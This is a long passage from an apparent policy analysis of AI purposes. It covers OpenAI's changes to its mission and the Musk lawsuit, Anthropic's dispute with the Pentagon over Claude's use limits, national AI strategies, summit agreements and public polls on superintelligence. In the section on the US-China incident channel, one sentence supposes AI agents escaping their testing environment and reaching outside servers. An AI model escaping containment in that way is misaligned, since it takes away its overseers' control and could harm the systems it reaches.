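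OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what counts as a safety or security decision. Releasing a dangerous model surely counts. Setting a price that poor countries can't afford probably doesn't, so directors would be free to consider profit in that decision. A contract to supply the military could be classified either way.

### Musk v. OpenAI

As one of OpenAI's original donors, Elon Musk tried to enforce its purpose. He had given about $38 million, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

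In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately but let the dispute go towards trial. She indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding arrangement to use money for a stated purpose (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) replied in an October filing that there was no such trust, and that even if there were, Musk would have no standing (the right to bring a particular claim to court) to enforce it. Donors to charities often lack standing because the law usually treats a completed gift as no longer theirs and leaves supervision to the attorney general.

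In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyers promised to appeal. Any appeal will probably concern a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. So even if Musk wins an appeal, he may get only another chance to argue that OpenAI breached its mission.

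Time limits are a particular problem when a purpose changes gradually. Someone who sued in 2019, when OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, would have been told that the profit caps and the nonprofit's control protected the mission. Someone who waited until both were in doubt risked being told that the warning signs had been there for years. Public officials have more time, since California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. They also don't compete with the defendant. Musk owns a rival AI developer and had wanted control of OpenAI himself, so a jury had reason to doubt that he was acting for humanity. But few people without a commercial interest could have paid for such a case.

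### Who pays for the purpose

OpenAI's nonprofit has had the legal power to overrule the business since 2019. Its directors used that power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The episode showed that a board can't easily use its powers against the staff and investors the organisation depends on, though the dispute was not clearly about the mission.

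The 2024 investment made that dependence explicit. Investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured, so keeping the old structure would have left it billions of dollars in debt. The investors got shares without caps, but the nonprofit kept control, which suggests that a determined regulator can offset some of this pressure. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, nevertheless told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit imposing its values. The two delayed models are some evidence against his view, although little is known about why the committee asked for the delays.

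The nonprofit's wealth, like the investors', now depends on the company's value. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with rights and shares in the company worth some $167 billion. If halting a model lowered the value of that stake by just 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times what it gave away in grants in 2025. Its directors might reasonably think that the money could have been used to cure diseases. The safety committee is supposed to ignore such considerations, but the nonprofit now has a financial interest in the committee's decisions.

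*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with two developers that have different legal forms. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects some of its directors. Lévesque finds that all three favour money when it conflicts with their mission, mainly because building AI takes so much capital. If she is right, the choice of legal form matters less than its advocates hope. The best counterexample is from February 2026, when Anthropic refused a demand from the American military.

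### A customer that rejected the limits

Anthropic's terms let national security agencies use its Claude models for many purposes, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the later court opinion to describe what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept. The company refused on the second day. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

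Unlike "benefit humanity", these two prohibitions were specific enough for both sides to know what Anthropic was refusing. The company had also written them into its contracts, so it could insist on them without persuading a regulator or a court that its mission required them. It could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. The designation threatened much more revenue, because military contractors are also customers. Holding to the limits may have helped Anthropic attract staff and other buyers, but a company that always put money first would probably have accepted some compromise wording.

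The Pentagon had reasons that don't depend on hostility to safety. An official memorandum noted that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of the model in a sensitive operation abroad. A commander has to know that his software will keep working during a mission. There is also a democratic argument that the elected government, rather than Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. People who want developers to stick to their purposes may feel differently when they oppose a developer's purpose.

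The courts have so far ruled differently on two separate designations. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one, which the Pentagon had made under a procurement statute. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the Pentagon had made under a broader 2018 law. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. It did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant to cover sabotage and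 similar deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

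If it survives, keeping any limit that a powerful customer dislikes will cost developers more. The problem with OpenAI's purpose was that hardly anyone could enforce it. Anthropic kept to its limits and lost the customer, which may lead the next developer to promise less.

### When a mission should change

OpenAI defends its changes by arguing that nobody could have written the right rules in 2016 or 2018. Under Altman's fifth principle, adaptability, the company has to update its positions as it learns. He gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing, a worry he now calls misplaced. Changes can also make the company more cautious. OpenAI's original promise to share its plans openly would be dangerous to keep to the letter today, when a published method might help someone build a weapon. OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter that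 safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

The defence is harder to make about money, but it partly holds. The founders learned that AGI would cost far more than donors would give. If the laboratory had stayed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", it might have kept its promise but had no influence on how anyone built AGI, and it would not have endowed the largest charity in the United States.

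Other charities have changed their purposes for good reasons. The March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines had largely beaten the disease. Courts can also redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, but a judge has to agree that circumstances have changed. OpenAI has mostly decided for itself when its circumstances had changed, and several of the words it removed might have cost it money.

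A fair test of a revision is whether new knowledge has made the old commitment worse at serving the same end. Dropping the promise of openness passes this test, at least in part. The promise to stop and assist is different, because OpenAI made it fearing a late-stage race without time for precautions, and that fear looks better founded now than in 2018. There may still be a case for dropping it, since joining forces with the leader could concentrate power in one project and might break competition law. OpenAI has not made this case publicly, although Altman promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

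Under its agreement with California, OpenAI can change its mission if the nonprofit consents and gives the attorney general notice. The notice requirement doesn't cover changes to the Charter. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it still intends to keep the promise, and what it has done to prepare in case it has to.

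## What governments want from advanced AI and what they have agreed

California can make OpenAI account for its mission, but nobody has similar power over a national government. Governments set out their own purposes for AI in strategies, laws and orders, then take them into negotiations with each other. The table compares four governments and a group of African states, based mostly on their official texts from 2025 and 2026.

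| | Economic growth | Military advantage | Control or protection of society | Science and development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The world's largest AI industry | An open aim, "Military AI Dominance" | Defence against hackers; official models free of "ideological bias" | New materials, chemicals and drugs |
| China | AI in nearly every industry by 2030 | Missing from its main AI policy but present in Communist Party plans | Policing, monitoring of online information, help for workers at risk | Faster discovery; help for poorer countries |
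| European Union | More data centres and wider use by business | Outside its AI law but in its defence plans | Protection of health, safety and basic rights | Shared computing for scientists |
| India | Growth across the whole country | In its defence ministry's plans | Labels on AI-made content and fast removal of unlawful posts | Farming, health, education, Indian languages |
| African states (Kigali declaration) | Jobs and more competitive industries | Not among the declared goals | Ethical AI and control over their own data | Skills, computing and research on the continent |

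### Growth, science and development

All of these governments want AI to grow their economies and make their scientists more productive. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicts that Americans will use AI to discover new materials and make new chemicals. It also describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". President Trump's January 2025 order, which the Department of War (2026) quotes in its strategy, treats American dominance in AI as a means to "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

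China's plans focus more on using AI than on building the most powerful model. The main one is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Science comes first among its six fields, and the plans also cover crop breeding, elder care and diagnosis. None of the numerical targets concerns AGI, but the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* places the policy within the 2017 strategy for global leadership in AI that had worried Elon Musk.

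The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, from April 2025, also aims for leadership. It proposes up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers and wants AI that works in its many languages. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared that they would build up skills, data and computing on the continent, and proposed a $60 billion fund to pay for it.

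Developing countries often want AI for the same things as everyone else but start with far fewer resources. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no computing hubs for AI. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance of 42 countries and organisations called Smart Africa, told a UN meeting that "People don't want better AI, they want better jobs, better health" (ITU, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

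Some governments also worry about depending on others. Boy (2025), in *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority*, collected observations from UN development staff in 16 countries, several of whom had come across concerns about foreign influence and colonial legacy. These are staff impressions and don't represent national opinion, but they help explain why the Kigali declaration emphasizes African control of data and computing so strongly. A government that wants this control would not be satisfied with an American company providing every citizen with an excellent free tutor.

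### Protecting citizens and watching them

Governments differ most over how AI should serve or control their own citizens. The EU's 2024 AI Act protects people partly by restricting the state. It bans systems that score people on their social behaviour, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. China's AI Plus policy combines control with protection. The State Council wants more AI in "public security early warning" and in identifying information online, and it also wants AI to help with disaster rescue and assess which jobs are at risk.

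The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm, according to a translator's note in the English version of AI Plus, so the translators had to choose between the two each time it appeared. When Chinese and European diplomats both call for safe AI, one may be worried about models malfunctioning and the other about models helping people to organise unrest.

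American officials write about protection mostly as defence against hackers and foreign rivals. Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and design a voluntary scheme for inspecting the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The 2025 action plan also has a more political aim. Under it, federal agencies would buy only models that the government judges to be free of ideological bias.

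### Military advantage

Of the five, only the United States puts military advantage near the front of its general AI plan. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Trump's remark in the plan that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders the strategy that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, he called AI adoption "a race" and wanted it to make American forces "more lethal and efficient".

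Other governments also want AI for war, but they say so mainly outside their general AI strategies, so someone who compared only those strategies would wrongly conclude that America was almost alone. China's AI Plus mentions "maintaining and shaping national security" in a single phrase about public safety, but in October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for faster integration of mechanised, computerised and "intelligentised" forces. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, while the Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 lists AI among Europe's priorities. India's defence ministry has listed AI among the technologies that its forces will need over the next 15 years.

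Military advantage and "dominance" differ from the other purposes because a country can only have them over somebody else. If India uses AI to cure a disease, France loses nothing and will probably get the cure too, but the two countries can't both have the stronger army.

### Governments at odds with themselves

The American texts conflict over whether to sell China AI chips for the sake of growth or withhold them for military advantage. Trump wants the United States to dominate AI, yet his administration lets Nvidia sell China its H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to more advanced chips in November, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked about differences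 with the commerce secretary over such restrictions, but then played those differences down.

In his June 2026 order, Trump tries to satisfy two aims at once. He writes that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also creates new security concerns. He asks for a classified test to identify the most dangerous hacking abilities, but forbids officials to treat the order as authority to require licences. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes a debate within the administration and says Trump had delayed the order the month before over concerns about regulation. The order doesn't mention "human flourishing", the first of the three goals in his January 2025 order, though an order about cybersecurity has less reason to.

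China describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promotes open-source models, but also wants to lead. These aims are compatible up to a point, since giving models away can win users and influence. They would conflict if an openly released model could help foreign hackers attack Chinese hospitals. Growth and social stability are also in tension in AI Plus, which calls for AI agents almost everywhere while steering investment towards areas that create jobs.

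In Europe and India the conflict is between growth and protection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, partly to reduce the burden on business. The same month, the Indian government published guidelines in which it listed "innovation over restraint" as a principle and saw no need for a general AI law. But in February 2026 it required platforms to label AI-made content and shortened their deadline for removing unlawful posts to three hours.

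Diplomats who negotiate about AI rarely represent a single national purpose. The agreements they may sign depend partly on which ministry wrote their instructions.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The modern series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In a joint declaration, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration set no limit on what anyone could build and had no means of enforcement. Its main results were further summits and an international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

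In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement in Paris that called for AI to be inclusive, sustainable, open and safe. The statement set broad goals and, again, had no means of enforcement. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The Americans gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain seems to have refused because the text lacked substance, and the United States because it disliked the text's direction. Sunstein described people supporting the same rule for different reasons, and here two governments rejected the same statement for different reasons.

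A year later, both countries and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration on sharing AI's benefits. Beyond that broad goal, the declaration contains voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of useful AI applications, but no limits or penalties. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, which he evidently considered compatible with endorsing the declaration.

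The United States refused to endorse the Paris summit's text but endorsed New Delhi's. A change of purpose can't easily explain this, because Trump was president both times and had declared dominance as his aim before Paris. The New Delhi text put more emphasis on growth and voluntary projects and less on governance. But the host and the state of trade negotiations with India had also changed, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that the wording made the difference.

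Also in February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss the responsible use of AI by armed forces. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, even though the list wasn't binding. The United States and China both declined to sign, though both endorsed sharing AI's benefits that same month.

### Two days in Geneva

The summits before New Delhi left most of the world out. Camelli and de Mooij cite a figure of 118 countries that took no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a forum for everyone, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it meets for only two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Governments, companies and researchers use it to exchange experience and discuss reports from a scientific panel of 40 experts, but they may not negotiate there.

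At the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, participants discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. According to the ITU, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab pointed to a shortage of people able to oversee AI, which gets less attention than the shortage of chips. Developing countries also wanted help with testing and buying AI and with reporting incidents. Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, said concentrated "commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting AI's speed and direction.

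The Dialogue sets only a procedure, with nothing to enforce, yet it has opponents. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against. China says in AI Plus that it wants the UN to be "the primary channel" for governing AI worldwide. Each position fits its government's interests. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so it has less to gain from a forum in which every state has a voice, while China, as a challenger, can find allies there.

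Camelli and de Mooij hope the Dialogue will lead to a common roadmap, with annexes on testing, access to computing and other subjects that governments could negotiate. They suggest using the time before the second meeting, in May 2027, to prepare for it. Governments aren't allowed to negotiate in the Dialogue, so they would have to do so elsewhere.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). They made more progress when they met in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety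 channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

This agreement is also a procedure. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments haven't made clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what they would tell each other. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped their testing environment and reached servers in Ohio, a quick call from Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would also reveal how capable the agents were. Nothing published obliges either government to make such a call.

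According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the American order of 29 September applies the new term to everything US law already defines as AI, including quite ordinary systems. The term therefore doesn't mean that the leaders negotiated about machines far beyond human ability. China's state news agency was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

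The leaders met again that month in Shenzhen, and this time they may have agreed to a limit on military uses of AI. Bessent, who was there, told an interviewer that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he also said, more narrowly, that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

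These two versions would permit very different things. If a general ordered an attack by 500 drones that chose their own targets, it would comply with the narrow version because a human launched it, but break the broad one because machines made hundreds of decisions about whom to kill. Even the broad version might allow an officer to approve a target every two seconds without looking at it.

Only the American side has described this agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for better coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI that always remains "under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xi and President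 Biden set a precedent in November 2024 by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also unenforced, but both governments published it and its subject was clearer.

| Agreement | What it mainly fixes | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | A procedure, with a shared warning about risk | Nothing |
| Paris, 2025 | Broad ends | Nothing |
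| New Delhi, 2026 | A broad end and voluntary projects | Nothing |
| UN Dialogue in Geneva, 2026 | A procedure | Nothing to enforce |
| Washington, September 2026 | A procedure | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A limit, by the American account | Nothing |

### Whether different purposes are the obstacle

Governments' purposes for AI don't reliably predict whether they will agree. The United States and China, though rivals with different aims, have a channel for incidents and perhaps an understanding on military AI. Britain and France want much the same from AI, mainly growth, better science and stronger defence, yet Britain refused to sign the statement that France had organised.

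But none of these agreements requires a state to change what it was already doing, whether by building fewer data centres, delaying a model or giving up a weapon. When the subject came closer to something that governments want and might have to give up, as in A Coruña, most of them refused to endorse even a list of principles. Governments' purposes for AI may therefore block agreement earlier, when diplomats decide what to leave out of the text. The EU's AI Act covers recruitment software but exempts weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on the subject, leaves out national defence and lets states exempt their national security work.

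The difficulty between the United States and China also comes more from their shared aim of leading, which only one of them can achieve, than from differences in purpose. Like rival developers, they could keep racing even if they would use the most powerful AI for the same ends.

Distrust is a rival explanation for why the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a channel but no mutual restraint. A government can use a warning from a country it doesn't trust, but restraining itself is dangerous if the other side is cheating. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes disputes over AI chips and export controls that remain unresolved despite the public show of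 friendliness. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though, because the United States and Britain trust each other with nuclear secrets and haven't agreed on a common limit for AI development either.

The difficulty of verification seems to explain the lack of enforcement better than it explains the choice of subjects. An inspector can't tell by examining a drone whether a human will choose its targets, since a software update could change that overnight. A large data centre is much easier to find, because it needs a big building and as much electricity as a city. If verification were the main obstacle, we might expect limits on data centres to come first, but the leaders took up human involvement in military decisions, which is harder to check and requires them to give up less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and also a bargain that gives states a reason to let them in.

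Domestic politics explains some of the changes in position. The United States signed at Bletchley under Biden and refused to sign in Paris three weeks after Trump took office. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government that won't bind its companies at home is unlikely to let a treaty do so. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Still, a change of president may alter policy less than the speeches suggest. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden sees some continuity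 between Trump's voluntary scheme and the commitments Biden obtained from developers in 2023.

These explanations are hard to separate. Americans distrust China partly because they think it wants to dominate, and that distrust then makes regulation at home less popular. There are also only a handful of agreements, and the same few governments shaped most of them. More importantly, endorsing a non-binding statement requires so little of a government that outsiders can't tell whether it shares the statement's purpose, tolerates it or wanted good publicity. The record doesn't show whether rivals would accept a limit on AI that required real sacrifices, because no government has formally proposed one to a rival.

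The EU comes closest to a real test of whether governments that disagree about AI can accept binding rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted companies that build general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, while other members and the European Parliament wanted legal duties. They compromised within months, and the 27 members accepted a binding law with large fines. But the EU already had a court, a common market worth staying in and a voting system that doesn't give each government a veto over such laws. The law also excludes military AI.

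The channel between Washington and Beijing could be a smaller test of the same kind. To make it work, the two governments will have to decide which incidents they must report, and a useful list would require each to give up some secrecy about what its AI can do. If they agree on a list and one of them then reports an incident that embarrasses it, that will be better evidence that rivals can hold themselves to an agreement than another declaration with 90 signatures.

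## Whether the public and AI researchers want the same things

Governments and developers usually claim to act for the public when they say what AI is for, and there are now enough polls of the public to check this claim. The results can look contradictory. Most Americans would welcome AI that cures diseases, but most also think AI is developing too fast, and most oppose building the kind of machine that some developers expect to find the cures. The contradiction is partly real and partly a result of what the pollsters asked and whom they reached.

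### Hopes for AI and hopes for oneself

In one of the largest surveys, conducted for Anthropic (2026) between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Nearly half (48%) chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second with 36%, and technological progress and making life easier in general tied for third with 23% each.

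That December, Anthropic also invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, conducted by a version of Claude. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude put each person's answer into one category. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted professional excellence, meaning AI would do their routine tasks and leave them the more valuable work. Others wanted to grow as people (13.7%), get help organising their lives (13.5%) or have more free time (11.1%). Only 9.4% mainly wanted societal transformation, which includes curing disease and ending poverty.

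Asking what AI would do "for you" invites a personal answer, so the results don't show that Americans are more public-spirited than Claude users. A nurse might sincerely tell the interviewer that she wants help with her paperwork and then, given a list of hopes for AI, just as sincerely tick curing cancer.

The scoring also makes the two figures hard to compare. The Americans had three choices each, so a hope could reach 48% without being most people's favourite, and picking three of the 17 at random would give each hope an 18% chance of being chosen. Each Claude user counted towards only one category, so a person who wanted both a promotion and a cure for Alzheimer's appeared under one of them. Hopes about health could fall under personal transformation, if people wanted AI to improve their own physical health, or under societal transformation, as with a Polish engineer who hoped for a cure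 for a daughter's neural disorder.

One advantage of the interviews over a list is that Claude could ask people what was behind their first answer. Many people began with productivity but turned out to want something else. A Colombian office worker wanted to be more efficient, and was pleased that this had left time to cook with their mother one Tuesday. A multiple-choice survey would probably have recorded the wish for efficiency but not the reason for it.

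Anthropic sells AI and chose the questions in both studies, which is reason for suspicion. Still, the survey of Americans found little trust in AI companies. Only 15% trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, lower than for any other institution listed, including the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%). The interviews deserve more caution because Claude conducted them and every participant already used Claude. About 23,000 participants were in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The survey included people who don't use AI, but only those who were online, and its question about hopes for AI is awkward for people who don't want AI to exist.

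Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Americans now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026), which carried out the poll with Bentley University, found that views of AI had worsened most among young adults.

### Communities and countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into AI, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what would make AI beneficial for their community. In its *Built on Shared Knowledge*, three answers tied at 21%: creating and protecting jobs, making healthcare accessible, and improving education.

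The respondents also chose between two futures in which AI does most tasks, one where everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and one where everyone has a guaranteed income. They preferred guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%, but for different reasons. Three-quarters of Indonesians agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 10% of Buddhists. Others wanted to keep working because work gave them purpose and company. This resembles what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it, although the respondents did not have to negotiate theirs.

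What people wanted also depended on who would provide it. When the project asked what their community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. When it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people and 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them, and 56% did distrust their own government. If so, a government that looked only at the first answer would wrongly conclude that it had a mandate to run those services.

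The project says that this was not a representative poll. It recruited people online, and 67% of them were under 35. Its seven earlier rounds involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* calls them "a representative sample of the globe", although they still had to take part online. In those rounds, 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected it to make it worse, but 55% expected good jobs to become harder to find. While 55% trusted AI chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

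Hopes and fears about AI vary a good deal by country. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would improve society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, then the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Wealth may not fully explain these differences. Ipsos (2026) suggests that countries may divide more by their attitudes to the status quo than by their level of development. Rich countries also differ among themselves. In a nine-country survey described in Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, 50% of Americans but 35% of continental Europeans thought AI's effects on society were already negative.

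People in different countries also want AI for different things. In Anthropic's interviews, Africans and South Asians were especially likely to want help starting a business, often because they couldn't get funding or hire staff, while North Americans were more likely to want help managing a busy life. A slowdown that suited most Americans might look to a Ugandan entrepreneur like rich countries stopping poorer ones from catching up.

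### Whether people want superintelligence at all

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, sponsored the most detailed poll on whether to build such machines. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI, roughly AGI, would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI, roughly superintelligence, would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks.

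Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that respondents liked many of the things these systems might do. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI for 83%, and wider access to education and healthcare was one for 75%. Support was lower for more ambitious aims, with 58% saying that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proved safe and controllable. Expert-level AI met less resistance. For that, 17% would never develop it, 40% would halt development until it was safe, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

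The 64% combines about 30% of all respondents, who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, with about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. The institute used a poll to argue that superintelligence lacks public buy-in, as Hardin does in its announcement of the campaign. This survey supports that claim under present conditions. But it also suggests that most Americans don't rule out superintelligence permanently, so a developer who could demonstrate safety might persuade many of them.

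The descriptions may have affected the answers. Respondents read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which would worry most people hearing it for the first time. They also read that superhuman AI could make scientific discoveries far beyond human ability, which might have made some of them more favorable toward it.

A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The 64% from 2025 includes people who chose the option of accepting superhuman AI once it was safe. In 2026, people with that view had to decide whether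 it counted as opposition, so the lower figure doesn't mean that opposition fell.

British opinion looks similar. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, in which 60% favoured a ban on developing smarter-than-human models and 87% wanted laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for tighter rules. In its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), it says that 73% favour halting the quick development of superintelligence. The 13-point difference may come from the word "quick", since someone could want to halt quick development and still accept slow development.

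Most of the prominent polls on building superintelligence come from the United States and Britain, which are among the countries most pessimistic about AI. A worldwide survey with the same question might find less opposition.

### How the question changes the answer

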